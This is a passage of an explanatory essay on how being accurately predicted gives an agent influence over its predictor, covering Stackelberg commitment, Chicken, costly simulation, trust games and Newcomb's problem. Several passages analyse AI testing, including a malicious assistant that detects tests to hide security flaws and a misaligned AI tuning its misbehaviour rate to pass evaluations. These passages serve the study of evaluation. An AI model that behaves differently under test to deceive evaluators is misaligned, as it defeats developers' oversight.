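# How Being Accurately Predicted Gives a Strategic Agent Influence over Its Predictor

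## How can being predicted give an agent influence?

Strategic prediction means forecasting the behaviour of an agent that has its own aims and may know about the forecast. The predictor makes the forecast and acts on it, and the predicted agent is the one whose behaviour is forecast. Lenders do this when they estimate whether an applicant will repay, and so do operators of spam filters, since spammers study the filters. Prediction can be more exact when the agent is software, because anyone who holds an AI agent's source code can run it in a sandbox and see what the agent will do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses this possibility using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

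If a predictor adjusts its action to what the agent is about to do, the agent's choice also determines the predictor's action. Being predicted can therefore give the agent influence, even though foresight seems to favour the predictor. A game with two players and two actions each is enough to show how valuable this influence can be.

### A game with and without prediction

The predictor picks a row, U or D, and the agent picks a column, L or R. In each cell the predictor's payoff comes first and the agent's second. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the commitment game.

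| | Agent plays L | Agent plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor plays U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Predictor plays D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose neither side sees the other's choice. If the predictor plays U, the agent gets 3 from L and 2 from R. If the predictor plays D, the agent gets 1 from L and 0 from R. L gives the agent one unit more in both cases, so it is a dominant action, meaning one that beats the alternatives whatever the other player does. The predictor has no dominant action, because its best response (the action that gives it the most, given what the other player does) is D against L and U against R. Since it can work out that the agent will play L, it plays D. The predictor gets 2 and the agent gets 1. The pair D, L is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

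Now let the predictor see the agent's choice in advance and always best-respond to it. If the agent chooses L, the predictor plays D and the agent gets 1. If the agent chooses R, the predictor plays U and the agent gets 2. So the agent chooses R, and the predictor gets 1, half of what it got without foresight, even though it predicts perfectly and responds without error. The predictor would like to threaten to play D regardless, but once it foresees R, playing D would give it 0 instead of 1.

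Being accurately predicted puts the agent in the position of a player who can commit to a strategy, fixing it irrevocably and letting the other side see it before responding. Game theorists call such a player a Stackelberg leader, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described the advantage in 1934 for firms competing on quantity. The follower is the player who sees the commitment and best-responds. The Stackelberg value is the most a leader can get by committing to one strategy against a follower. In this game, that value is 2 for an agent that must commit to a definite action. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove more generally that a predictor that always simulates the other player turns any finite two-player game into one in which the simulated player leads.

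A promise would not have the same effect, as Conitzer (2016) points out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* for a game with the same structure. If the agent merely announced R, it would still earn an extra unit by switching to L at the last moment, so the predictor would expect the switch and play D. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) recounts the economist Thomas Schelling's view that a commitment helps only if it is irreversible and reliably communicated. A perfect forecast meets both requirements without any effort by the agent, because the predictor receives it and it matches the agent's final action, including any last-moment switch.

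The leader doesn't have to move first. In the game, the agent leads even though it moves after the predictor. In repeated interactions, the party that adapts more slowly leads, according to *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021). Suppose a company retrains its spam filter every couple of hours, while spammers rewrite their emails once a week. Tailoring an email to today's filter is wasted effort, so a spammer should write the one that will do best against the filter after retraining. This makes the spammer the leader. The predictor sometimes benefits too. Zrnic and colleagues prove that in one standard learning problem, logistic regression with features that people can alter, both sides do better when the agents lead.

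How much the agent can gain also depends on what the predictor foresees. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a predictor that learns the agent's exact action from one that learns only the probability of each action. Suppose the agent plays L with probability p, and the predictor foresees p but not the draw. The predictor's expected payoff is then 1 − p from U and 2p from D, so U remains a best response as long as p is at most 1/3. While the predictor plays U, the agent's expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The agent therefore raises p to 1/3 and gets 7/3, leaving the predictor 2/3. (At exactly 1/3 the predictor is indifferent, so these figures assume it breaks the tie in the agent's favour. Otherwise the agent keeps p just below 1/3.) Against a predictor that foresees the draw itself, the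 agent averages 2 − p, so it does best by never playing L.

### What the influence depends on

For the agent to gain from playing R, the forecast has to track what the agent will choose, somebody has to act on the forecast, and the agent has to know both.

Being predicted gives an agent no influence if the prediction doesn't depend on what the agent chooses. Suppose the predictor relies on an old file that reads "R" whatever this agent is going to do. The predictor plays U, and the agent chooses L because it yields 3 and R yields only 2. If the file reads "L", the predictor plays D, and L is again better by one. Accuracy alone does not help the agent. A forecaster who writes "L" for every agent in the version without foresight will always be right, but the forecast would still have been "L" if the agent had chosen R, so choosing R would not have helped the agent.

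The forecast may also track the agent's action imperfectly. Suppose it is right with probability q whichever action the agent takes, and the predictor follows it mechanically. Then L gives the agent 3 − 2q on average and R gives 2q, so R is better when q exceeds 3/4. At q = 1/2, the forecast is no more accurate than a coin toss, and L is better by its usual margin of 1.

A predictor that allows for errors in its forecasts is harder for the agent to influence. If it is sure that the agent plays R, it will treat any forecast of L as an error and play U anyway, so the agent can switch to L without being punished. The agent therefore cannot play R for certain in any equilibrium, however rare the errors are. Bagwell (1995) used this kind of reasoning in *Commitment and observability in games* to conclude that even slight noise eliminates the leader's advantage. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied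 in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this holds only if players may not randomise. If they may, an equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome survives small noise. In the commitment game with a 1% error rate, the agent in that equilibrium plays R about 99.5% of the time. The predictor answers a forecast of R with U, but it answers a forecast of L with D only about half the time, and the agent averages 1.99. The old outcome, D and L, is also still an equilibrium, so theory alone does not settle which of them players would reach.

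Huck and Müller tested the question with economics students in Berlin. In their game, the leader's payoffs have the same pattern as the agent's above, with a dominant action that the leader does better to forgo. Followers saw a signal of the leader's move that was wrong 0%, 1% or 10% of the time, and everyone played five rounds against changing partners. With 1% noise, the number of leaders who chose the Stackelberg action rose from 13 of 20 in the first round to 19 of 20 in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. These results give little support to Bagwell's prediction as an account of behaviour, but the sample is small, and the followers saw a signal of a move already made, which is simpler than a forecast.

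An accurate forecast gives the agent no influence if the predictor doesn't act on it. If the predictor must commit to its row before the forecast arrives, or never reads the forecast, the row no longer depends on the agent's choice and L is dominant again. Giving the predictor the option to look is not enough either. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer find that when simulation is free but voluntary, the original equilibrium survives alongside the new one. In the original equilibrium, the predictor expects L and plays D without looking, and the agent, expecting that, plays L. Paying the predictor to look removes this equilibrium, because the predictor then always looks.

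Finally, if the agent doesn't know it is being predicted, it plays L because L is dominant. The predictor foresees this and plays D, so the predictor gets 2 and the agent gets 1. These are the same payoffs as without a forecast, so secret foresight doesn't hurt the predictor. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, proves more generally that a player cannot be worse off in equilibrium when its information improves and everyone else's stays the same. As Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) summarise Neyman's point in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, a player can be hurt by others knowing about its information. This is why the predictor's payoff falls from 2 to 1 when the agent knows about the forecast.

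Suppose an agent assigns probability r to the other player foreseeing its choice, and otherwise expects the other player to choose D, as in the ordinary game. Playing L gives the agent 1 either way, and playing R gives it 2r on average, so it should play R if r is greater than 1/2. If it plays R and the other player did not foresee this, the other player chooses D and both get nothing.

All these calculations let the forecast vary with the agent's choice. Since Robert Nozick discussed Newcomb's problem in 1969, philosophers have disagreed about whether an agent should reason this way when the forecast has already been made.

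### Influence, deception and forecasts that change outcomes

Three different effects can arise when a bank scores loan applicants. One applicant pays off old debts because the bank will notice, and becomes more likely to repay. Another opens several credit cards because the scoring formula rewards it, but is as likely to default as before. A third receives a poor score, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments push the borrower into default. Only the first applicant influences the predictor through real conduct. The second deceives it, and in the third case the bank's forecast changes the outcome.

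Research on machine learning with strategic users distinguishes the debt-payer from the card collector by whether their actions cause a change in the real outcome. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) separates features that affect the outcome from features that are only correlated with it. It calls changing the first kind "genuine improvement", as when a student studies harder to get into a school, and changing the second kind "gaming".

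In the commitment game, an agent that plays R and lets the predictor foresee it earns 2, and the predictor earns 1. If the agent could make the forecast read "R" and then play L, it would earn 3 and the predictor would earn nothing. This works only if the predictor does not suspect it. A predictor that knows the agent can fake the forecast will ignore it and go back to D, so the agent earns 1 instead of the 2 it could earn if everyone knew it could not deceive.

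Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with deceptive software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode until the test ended. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, use the case to explain what can go wrong when developers test AI systems. Suppose a developer thinks a coding assistant is equally likely to be sound or malicious, and assumes that a malicious one would insert a security flaw in 1% of tasks at random. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds of malice are below 1 in 20,000. But if a malicious assistant can recognise a test, it will pass all 1,000 just as a sound one would, so the results give no evidence about which kind it is. A system can behave differently under test without deliberate planning. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers tried to keep digital organisms from replicating fast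 by checking their replication rate in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast everywhere else.

An agent that cannot tell a test from deployment has no such option, because it has to act the same way in both. It can still influence the forecast, but only by changing how it actually behaves. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) analyses such simulation problems, in which an evaluator deploys an agent only if it behaves as intended in simulation. An agent that misbehaves with some fixed probability becomes exponentially less likely to pass as the number of simulated rounds grows. Testing also has what the paper calls a disciplining effect, which benefits the predictor. To get a favourable forecast, even a misaligned agent has reason to behave well most of the time, including in deployment.

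Some cases mix real conduct with deception. Zrnic and colleagues describe ride-hailing drivers who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to register a shortage and raise fares, and then log back on. The shortage is real while it lasts, but a platform that used it to predict how many drivers would be available in the next hour would be badly misled. An agent can also fake its motives. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) studies a leader that works out its best commitment from the follower's payoffs. The follower can test how the leader would respond to various invented payoffs and find the ones that lead to the best outcome for itself, so it can influence the leader's commitment even though the leader moves first.

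The bank's self-inflicted default is a case of performative prediction, in which a forecast affects the outcome it is about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, include both self-fulfilling and self-negating forecasts. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the examples of economic forecasts that move market prices and election forecasts that affect turnout. These effects can occur without anyone trying to manipulate the outcome. For example, when a navigation app names the fastest way home from a concert, enough drivers may take it to make it slow (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). The same paper describes the link to Stackelberg games. The forecaster leads by releasing its model and the people it makes forecasts about follow, which reverses the roles in the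 commitment game.

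## When does better prediction help the predictor, and when does it hurt?

In the commitment game, foresight halves the predictor's payoff. It can also lower the predictor's payoff in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each decides whether to swerve or drive straight. Each would most like to drive straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. The payoffs below follow that ranking, with the predictor's first. The −10 for a crash is only illustrative.

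| | Agent swerves | Agent drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Predictor drives straight** | 4, 2 | −10, −10 |

Suppose the predictor always foresees what the agent will do, and the agent knows this. If the agent swerves, the predictor drives straight and the agent gets 2. If the agent drives straight, the predictor has to swerve and the agent gets 4. So the agent drives straight, and the predictor gets 2.

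The political scientist Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), which concerns games between a person and a superior being. Philosophers of religion still discuss it, for example in *Game theory and omniscience* (2023). There are 78 structurally different games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Brams found the paradox in six of them, including Chicken. In all six, the result is the agent's best outcome but not the predictor's. In two further games, the predictor ranks the result lower than the agent does, and both would prefer another outcome that they cannot reach if the agent knows the predictor is omniscient. The small share of games with the paradox is not an estimate of how many real conflicts resemble Chicken.

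Whether prediction costs the predictor anything in Chicken depends on what would have happened without it. The game then has three equilibria. In one the agent swerves and the predictor gets 4, and in another the predictor swerves and gets 2. In the third, both players randomise, driving straight one time in 13, and each averages about 2.92. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that if the predictor always looks, only the equilibrium that favours the agent survives. This is a loss for a predictor that would otherwise have got 4 or 2.92, and makes no difference to one that would have swerved anyway. (They describe the randomised equilibrium in games of this type as worse for both players than either of the others. That isn't true of Chicken, where a player who swerves always gets at least 2, and gets 3 if the other swerves too.)

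### How accurate does the forecast have to be?

Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, worked out how accurate a forecast must be before it changes the agent's behaviour. Call the agent's actions s1 and s2, and the predictor's best responses to them t1 and t2. Let a12 be the agent's payoff when it plays s1 and the predictor plays t2, and so on. The forecast is right with probability p whichever action the agent takes, and the predictor always acts on it. The agent's expected payoffs are then:

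- from s1: a11·p + a12·(1 − p)
- from s2: a22·p + a21·(1 − p)

The two are equal at the threshold

p_t = (a21 − a12) / ((a21 − a12) + (a11 − a22)).

Here a11 − a22 is the agent's advantage from playing s1 when the forecast is right, and a21 − a12 is its disadvantage from playing s1 when the forecast is wrong. If both are positive, the agent plays s1 when p is above p_t. If both are negative, it plays s1 when p is below p_t. If the signs differ, one action is better at every level of accuracy.

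In Chicken, let s1 be driving straight, so that t1 is swerving. Then a11 = 4, a12 = −10, a21 = 3 and a22 = 2. Driving straight leaves the agent 13 worse off than swerving if the forecast is wrong and 2 better off if it is right, so the threshold is 13/15, or about 0.867. Below it, the agent swerves and the predictor averages 4p + 3(1 − p). Above it, the agent drives straight and the predictor averages 2p − 10(1 − p).

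| Accuracy of forecast | Agent's choice | Predictor's average payoff | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Swerve | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.86 | Swerve | 3.86 | 2.14 |
| 0.87 | Drive straight | 0.44 | 2.18 |
| 0.95 | Drive straight | 1.40 | 3.30 |
| 1.00 | Drive straight | 2.00 | 4.00 |

Up to the threshold, more accuracy helps the predictor and hurts the agent. One more percentage point of accuracy then lowers the predictor's payoff by 3.42, because the agent now benefits from risking a crash. Further improvements help both players, but even with perfect accuracy the predictor does worse than it would by predicting with a coin toss.

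Part of this collapse comes from the assumption that the predictor always acts on its forecast. A predictor with 87% accuracy that understood the game would know the agent would drive straight, and would dismiss any forecast of a swerve as an error. Always swerving would give it a payoff of 2, more than it would get by following a forecast with accuracy between 13/15 and 1. Ignoring the forecast avoids the crashes but doesn't restore the payoff of 3.86.

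People tend to follow imperfect signals, though. In the Berlin experiment by Huck and Müller, followers who received a noisy signal that the leader had made the Stackelberg move responded as if it were false in only 16 of 212 cases. Turning down information may not come naturally either. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* reports a bargaining experiment in which players could commit to not seeing the other side's demand. They learned to do so, as theory predicted, but only after a long time.

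### Games in which accuracy helps both sides

Brams and Kilgour also identify eight games in which an accurate enough forecast leads to an outcome that both players prefer to the ordinary equilibrium. They use one of these games to model the conflict between Israel and Iran over Iran's nuclear programme before the 2015 agreement. Israel is the predictor. The payoffs are ranks from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with Israel's listed first.

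| | Iran does not develop weapons | Iran develops weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Israel does not attack** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Israel attacks** | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |

Developing weapons is Iran's dominant action. Without a forecast, Israel expects Iran to develop them and attacks, so Israel gets its second-best outcome (ranked 3 out of 4) and Iran its third-best (ranked 2). Both countries would prefer that Iran not develop weapons and Israel not attack. If we treat these ranks as ordinary payoffs, the threshold formula gives 3/(3 + 1), or 3/4. When Israel's intelligence is right more often than that, Iran does better by not developing weapons, because Israel will probably detect its restraint and not attack.

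Three of the eight games have this structure, with a single equilibrium and another outcome that both players prefer. The other five have no equilibrium in which both players choose definite actions, and their threshold is 1/2. The thresholds depend on using ranks as payoffs. In one of the five games, raising the agent's best payoff from 4 to 9 moves the threshold from 1/2 to 7/9, because the agent has more to gain from a mistaken forecast.

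One of the five is Brams and Kilgour's model of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States is the predictor and the Soviet Union chooses whether to withdraw its missiles. Brams and Kilgour argue that the United States preferred an air strike to leaving the missiles in place, citing Robert Kennedy's statement that if the Soviets did not remove the bases, the Americans would. With that ranking, a forecast that the missiles would stay leads to an attack, so the Soviet Union does better to withdraw. Many analysts have instead treated the crisis as Chicken, in which case an accurate American forecast should have encouraged the Soviet Union to keep the missiles, since the United States would have foreseen this and backed down.

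The two historical cases are weak evidence that prediction produced cooperation. Brams and Kilgour chose the rankings knowing how each crisis had ended, and in the Cuban case a different ranking reverses the effect of prediction. They also acknowledge that economic sanctions, which their game leaves out, seem to have been a major reason Iran settled. The settlement did not last, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

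The assumption that the predictor always acts on its forecast matters here too, but in this case it benefits both players. Without it, Bagwell's argument about noisy signals applies. If Israel were certain of Iran's restraint, it would ignore any report to the contrary, and Iran could develop weapons safely.

Accurate prediction makes no difference if the predictor has a dominant action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. A predictor that best-responds will defect whether it forecasts cooperation or defection, so the agent has no reason to cooperate.

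### When the predictor has to pay for its forecast

Brams and Kilgour assume that the predictor has a forecast and uses it, whereas Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer let the predictor decide whether to get one. In their simulation games, the predictor can choose to simulate the agent instead of taking one of its usual actions. If it does, its payoff falls by c, but it learns the agent's exact action and best-responds. The agent has to choose without knowing whether the predictor is simulating it.

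Simulating is worth more to the predictor when it is less sure how to respond. Let P(b) be the probability that the agent takes action b, and u(a, b) the predictor's payoff when it answers with a. The value of information is

VoI = Σ_b P(b)·max_a u(a, b) − max_a Σ_b P(b)·u(a, b).

The first term is the predictor's average payoff if it can choose a separate response to each of the agent's actions. The second is its average payoff from the best single response to all of them. The difference, which is the value of information, is never negative, and it is zero if the predictor already knows what the agent will do. The predictor simulates if the value of information exceeds c and doesn't if it is below c. If they are equal, the predictor is indifferent and may simulate only some of the time.

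A subsidy makes c negative. Simulating is then better than any other action, because the predictor collects the subsidy and loses nothing by knowing more. The agent can therefore rely on the predictor to simulate it, which makes the agent the Stackelberg leader, as in the commitment game. If c is too high, the predictor never simulates and the original game is unchanged.

Between these extremes, simulation can build trust. Suppose Alice is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If Bobble cooperates, the money earns a $50,000 profit, which they split equally. But Bobble could instruct the AI to take the savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Expecting this, Alice keeps her money in the bank, and neither side gains anything. Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code, so that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in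 a sandbox and see what it will do.

This doesn't lead to perfect cooperation, because if Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, and Bobble would then have a reason to defect. In equilibrium, both sides randomise. Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. In thousands of dollars, blind trust gives Alice 25(1 − d) − 100d on average. Simulating gives her 25(1 − d) − 7, because she walks away if she finds that Bobble would defect. The two are equal when 100d = 7, so Bobble defects 7% of the time. Bobble gets 25 if it cooperates, but if it defects, it gets 150 only if Alice hasn't simulated it. It is indifferent if she trusts blindly with probability 25/150, or 1/6, so she simulates the other 5/6 of the time. Compared with no deal, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

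If the programmer charged only $2,000, Alice would still simulate 5/6 of the time, because that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Bobble would defect 2% of the time instead of 7%. Alice's average gain would rise to $22,500, while Bobble's would stay at $25,000. Cheaper prediction helps the predictor here by making the agent more reliable. These gains are not guaranteed, because the game also has equilibria without trust. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, Alice walks away without simulating, because she would find a cooperative AI too rarely to justify the original $7,000 fee.

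The agent can lose its influence when observing it is costly. A predictor that is sure what the agent will do has no reason to incur that cost, and an agent that expects not to be observed has no reason to act as a leader. Morgan and Vardy (2013) show that in many standard games, including Stackelberg's model of competing firms, a small cost of observation makes the equilibrium payoffs the same as if the follower could not observe the leader. Commitment regains its value if the players are boundedly rational. In the trust game, Bobble's occasional defections keep Alice uncertain enough to continue checking. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, shows that commitment can also keep its full value in an equilibrium with randomisation, in contests where the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy.

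Testing an AI system before deployment helps developers predict how it will behave once deployed. In an example by Kovařík and colleagues, the evaluator and the AI both get 0 if the evaluator does not deploy the AI. If the evaluator does deploy it, a misaligned AI gets 1 for misbehaving, and the evaluator gets 1 if the AI behaves well and −1 if it misbehaves. Suppose that the AI gets 0 for behaving well, that it cannot tell tests from deployment, and that it misbehaves with probability b each time. If the evaluator deploys the AI only after it behaves well in n tests, the AI's expected payoff is b(1 − b)ⁿ, which is highest at b = 1/(n + 1). With one test, the AI misbehaves half the time, the evaluator averages 0 and the AI averages 0.25. With nine tests, the AI misbehaves 10% of the time, the evaluator averages 0.31 and the AI averages 0.04. More testing therefore helps the evaluator and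 hurts the AI in this case. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* points out that extra tests do not hurt an AI that prefers to behave well, since it will behave well in all of them.

### Who gains

Simulation can help both players, either one of them, or neither. The table shows an example of each from Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, with the predictor's payoff first. The payoffs are for a predictor that always simulates, with nothing deducted for simulating.

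| Game | Without prediction | With prediction | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the number, from 1 to 10 | −0.8, 0.8 | 1, −1 | Predictor |
| Trust game (thousands of dollars) | 0, 0 | 25, 25 | Both |
| Commitment game | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | Agent |
| Joint project | 100, 100 | No project | Neither |

In the guessing game, both players pick a number. The agent pays the predictor 1 if the numbers match, and the predictor pays the agent 1 if they don't. The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that in zero-sum games simulation never makes the predictor worse off or the agent better off. The agent's choice still determines what the predictor does, but this doesn't help the agent, because the predictor's best response is the worst one for the agent.

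Both players can gain from better prediction when only a lack of trust prevents cooperation. More precisely, suppose that letting the agent commit to a definite action would always leave both players better off than in any equilibrium of the original game. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, leaving aside certain ties in the payoffs, simulation then creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to all the original ones, as long as simulating the agent reduces the predictor's payoff by a small enough amount. This result doesn't apply to the commitment game, because letting the agent commit makes the predictor worse off.

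Prediction can hurt both sides if cooperation depends on privacy. In the joint project example, the predictor invites the agent to help found a company, which would earn each of them 100. The agent would protect its share with a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. The predictor would go to jail for a wrong guess, so it wouldn't normally try to break in. But a predictor that can simulate the agent will learn the password and take the money. The agent foresees this and turns down the project. Both would be better off if simulation were too expensive to use.

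Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer construct a game in which both players gain only if simulating the agent reduces the predictor's payoff, but not by so much that the predictor never does it. Either player can refuse to take part, and the game is unfair to the predictor if it never simulates and unfair to the agent if the predictor always does. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that deciding whether simulation will help is co-NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every game. The problem is much easier when simulating reduces the predictor's payoff only slightly and the payoffs have no ties or other coincidences, because a computer can then find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

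### Agents that can randomise

Bobble's AI cannot hide its decision from Alice's programmer, even by choosing at random, because it has no source of randomness that nobody else can predict. If it had one, simulation would reveal only the probability of each action, which is the case that Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues study.

This change can eliminate the benefit of simulation in a trust game. Alice now considers lending $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will either cooperate, earning each of them $20,000, or steal the loan. Simulating the robot costs $2,000. If the simulation revealed the robot's exact action, the same calculation as for Bobble would apply. Bob would send a thieving robot 2% of the time, and Alice would gain $17,600 on average.

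But suppose simulation reveals only how often the robot cooperates. Bob can replace a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice will still trust it. He can keep lowering the rate to 5/6, or about 83.3%, where trusting the robot gives Alice 20 × 5/6 − 100 × 1/6 = 0. She needs a rate of at least 85% to recover the $2,000 cost of simulating, but she has already spent that money when she sees the result, so it doesn't affect whether she trusts the robot. She anticipates this and doesn't simulate. If she trusted Bob without simulating, he would send a robot that always steals, so she walks away and both get nothing. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation never creates an equilibrium better for both players if the agent can see the predictor's move before choosing its own.

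Alice does better if she can trust the robot partially. Suppose she can also choose a safer arrangement that earns each side $10,000 if the robot cooperates and limits the theft to $25,000 if it doesn't. The robot cannot tell which arrangement she has chosen. Full trust is now her best response only if the robot cooperates at least 75/85 (about 88.2%) of the time. Bob doesn't want to go below this rate, because Alice would switch to partial trust and he would earn less. At 88.2%, full trust is worth about $5,900 to Alice, which more than covers the $2,000.

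In the resulting equilibrium with these payoffs, Bob usually sends the 88.2% robot, but 8% of the time he sends one that always steals. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially. She gains about $3,400 on average and he gains about $17,200. Her alternative to full trust limits how untrustworthy Bob can make his usual robot, although he still gets most of the benefit.

Both sides can also do better when the predictor sees less. In the joint project, an agent that generates its password at random can keep it secret from a predictor that learns only probabilities. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues use this idea to build games in which cooperation is possible when the predictor foresees probabilities but not when it foresees exact actions.

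In all these games, only one side can simulate the other. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) considers AI agents that jointly observe a simulation of their own interaction, in which the simulated agents may observe a further simulation, and so on. No agent can be sure that it isn't being simulated. This setup is mathematically equivalent to repeating the original game indefinitely, with later rounds counting for less. Repetition can add cooperative equilibria, but also equilibria worse than any in the original game. The paper still predicts that joint simulation would usually benefit everyone, because each party would probably have to agree to it and would do so only if it expected to gain.

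## Does an agent have reason to use this influence once the prediction has been made?

In the commitment game, the agent gains by playing R because the predictor foresees R and plays U. But by the time the agent acts, the prediction has already been made, and playing L would give it one unit more than R whatever the prediction was. Does the agent still have a reason to play R? This is the question behind Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised.

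An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor has already examined the agent, and it put the million in box B only if it expected the agent to one-box.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes only box B** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
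| **Agent takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These payoffs have the same order as the agent's payoffs in the commitment game, with one-boxing in the place of R.

The dominance argument favours taking both boxes:

1. The predictor filled or left box B before the agent chose.
2. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in it.
3. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more if box B is full, and $1,000 more if it is empty.
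4. An agent should take the action that pays more in every situation it might be in, if it cannot change which situation that is.

The expected-value argument favours taking only box B:

1. The predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes.
2. Nothing else the agent knows about itself changes that probability.
3. An agent should judge each action by the average payoff it can expect, given that it takes that action.

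One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. One-boxing is better if p is above 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss. With 99% accuracy, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. For a small prize x and a large prize z, the threshold for p is 1/2 + x/(2z).

Both sides can agree on every fact about the boxes and still disagree about what the agent should hold fixed when it imagines choosing differently. In the dominance argument, the contents of box B stay the same, while in the expected-value argument they change with the choice.

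The premise about self-knowledge can also fail. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) discusses a story about a game-show oracle who is right 99% of the time. The oracle asks one contestant only whether the contestant is a graduate student in philosophy. If the contestant knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, she can work out that box B is empty, and the oracle's record with other people gives her no reason to one-box.

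### Three ways of reasoning about a past forecast

An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the action with the best effects. Its choice can't change what the predictor has already put in the boxes, so it takes both. A predictor that knows this leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that follows evidential decision theory chooses the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. One-boxing would be good evidence that box B is full, so it one-boxes and usually gets the $1 million.

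In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a third way of choosing, in which the agent asks what would happen if its own decision procedure gave a different output. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work, they give the same answer to the same sum. An agent that imagines its procedure ending in "take both" should therefore imagine an accurate predictor reaching the same result and leaving the box empty. So the agent one-boxes, without believing that it can change the past.

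Evidential and functional reasoners disagree when a correlation doesn't come from anyone modelling the agent. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. In the standard analysis, an evidential reasoner gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. A functional reasoner smokes, because the lesion doesn't depend on how the agent decides.

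When critics complain that followers of causal decision theory end up poor, its defenders reply that the predictor happens to reward irrational people. One could equally invent a predictor that rewards anyone who picks the first option in alphabetical order. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people choose, not how they reach the choice. That makes the test fairer than the alphabetical one, but it doesn't show that one-boxing is rational when the box is already full.

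Functional decision theory also has a gap. If the agent's procedure outputs "take one box", it does so as a matter of logic, so to consider taking both boxes, the agent has to suppose something logically impossible. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to compute probabilities under such a supposition, which they acknowledge is an open problem. The problem matters most for crude predictors. A perfect simulation clearly depends on the agent's procedure, but it is much less clear how much a guess based on a few past choices depends on it.

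The outcome for the predictor depends on how the agent reasons, whichever decision theory is right. In the commitment game, a causal reasoner plays L, so both sides get what they would get without a forecast. An evidential or functional reasoner plays R and gains the leader's advantage. In Brams and Kilgour's model of Israel and Iran, causal reasoning is bad for both sides. If Iran treats Israel's assessment as already fixed, it develops weapons and Israel attacks, just as they would without a forecast. In Chicken, causal reasoning alone doesn't determine the outcome. An agent that expects the predictor to swerve will drive straight, and one that expects the predictor to drive straight will swerve. If the predictor is accurate, either expectation will turn out to be correct.

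### How the predictor works

Two papers from 2026 approach this question by examining where the predictor's accuracy comes from. Neal points out that someone with enough money could stage Newcomb's problem today, because the predictor's accuracy need only be a little above 50%. The predictor could sort people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and use data on what people in each category chose before. Neal argues that taking both boxes is rational in such cases, because nothing a participant thinks while deliberating will change which category the predictor put them in.

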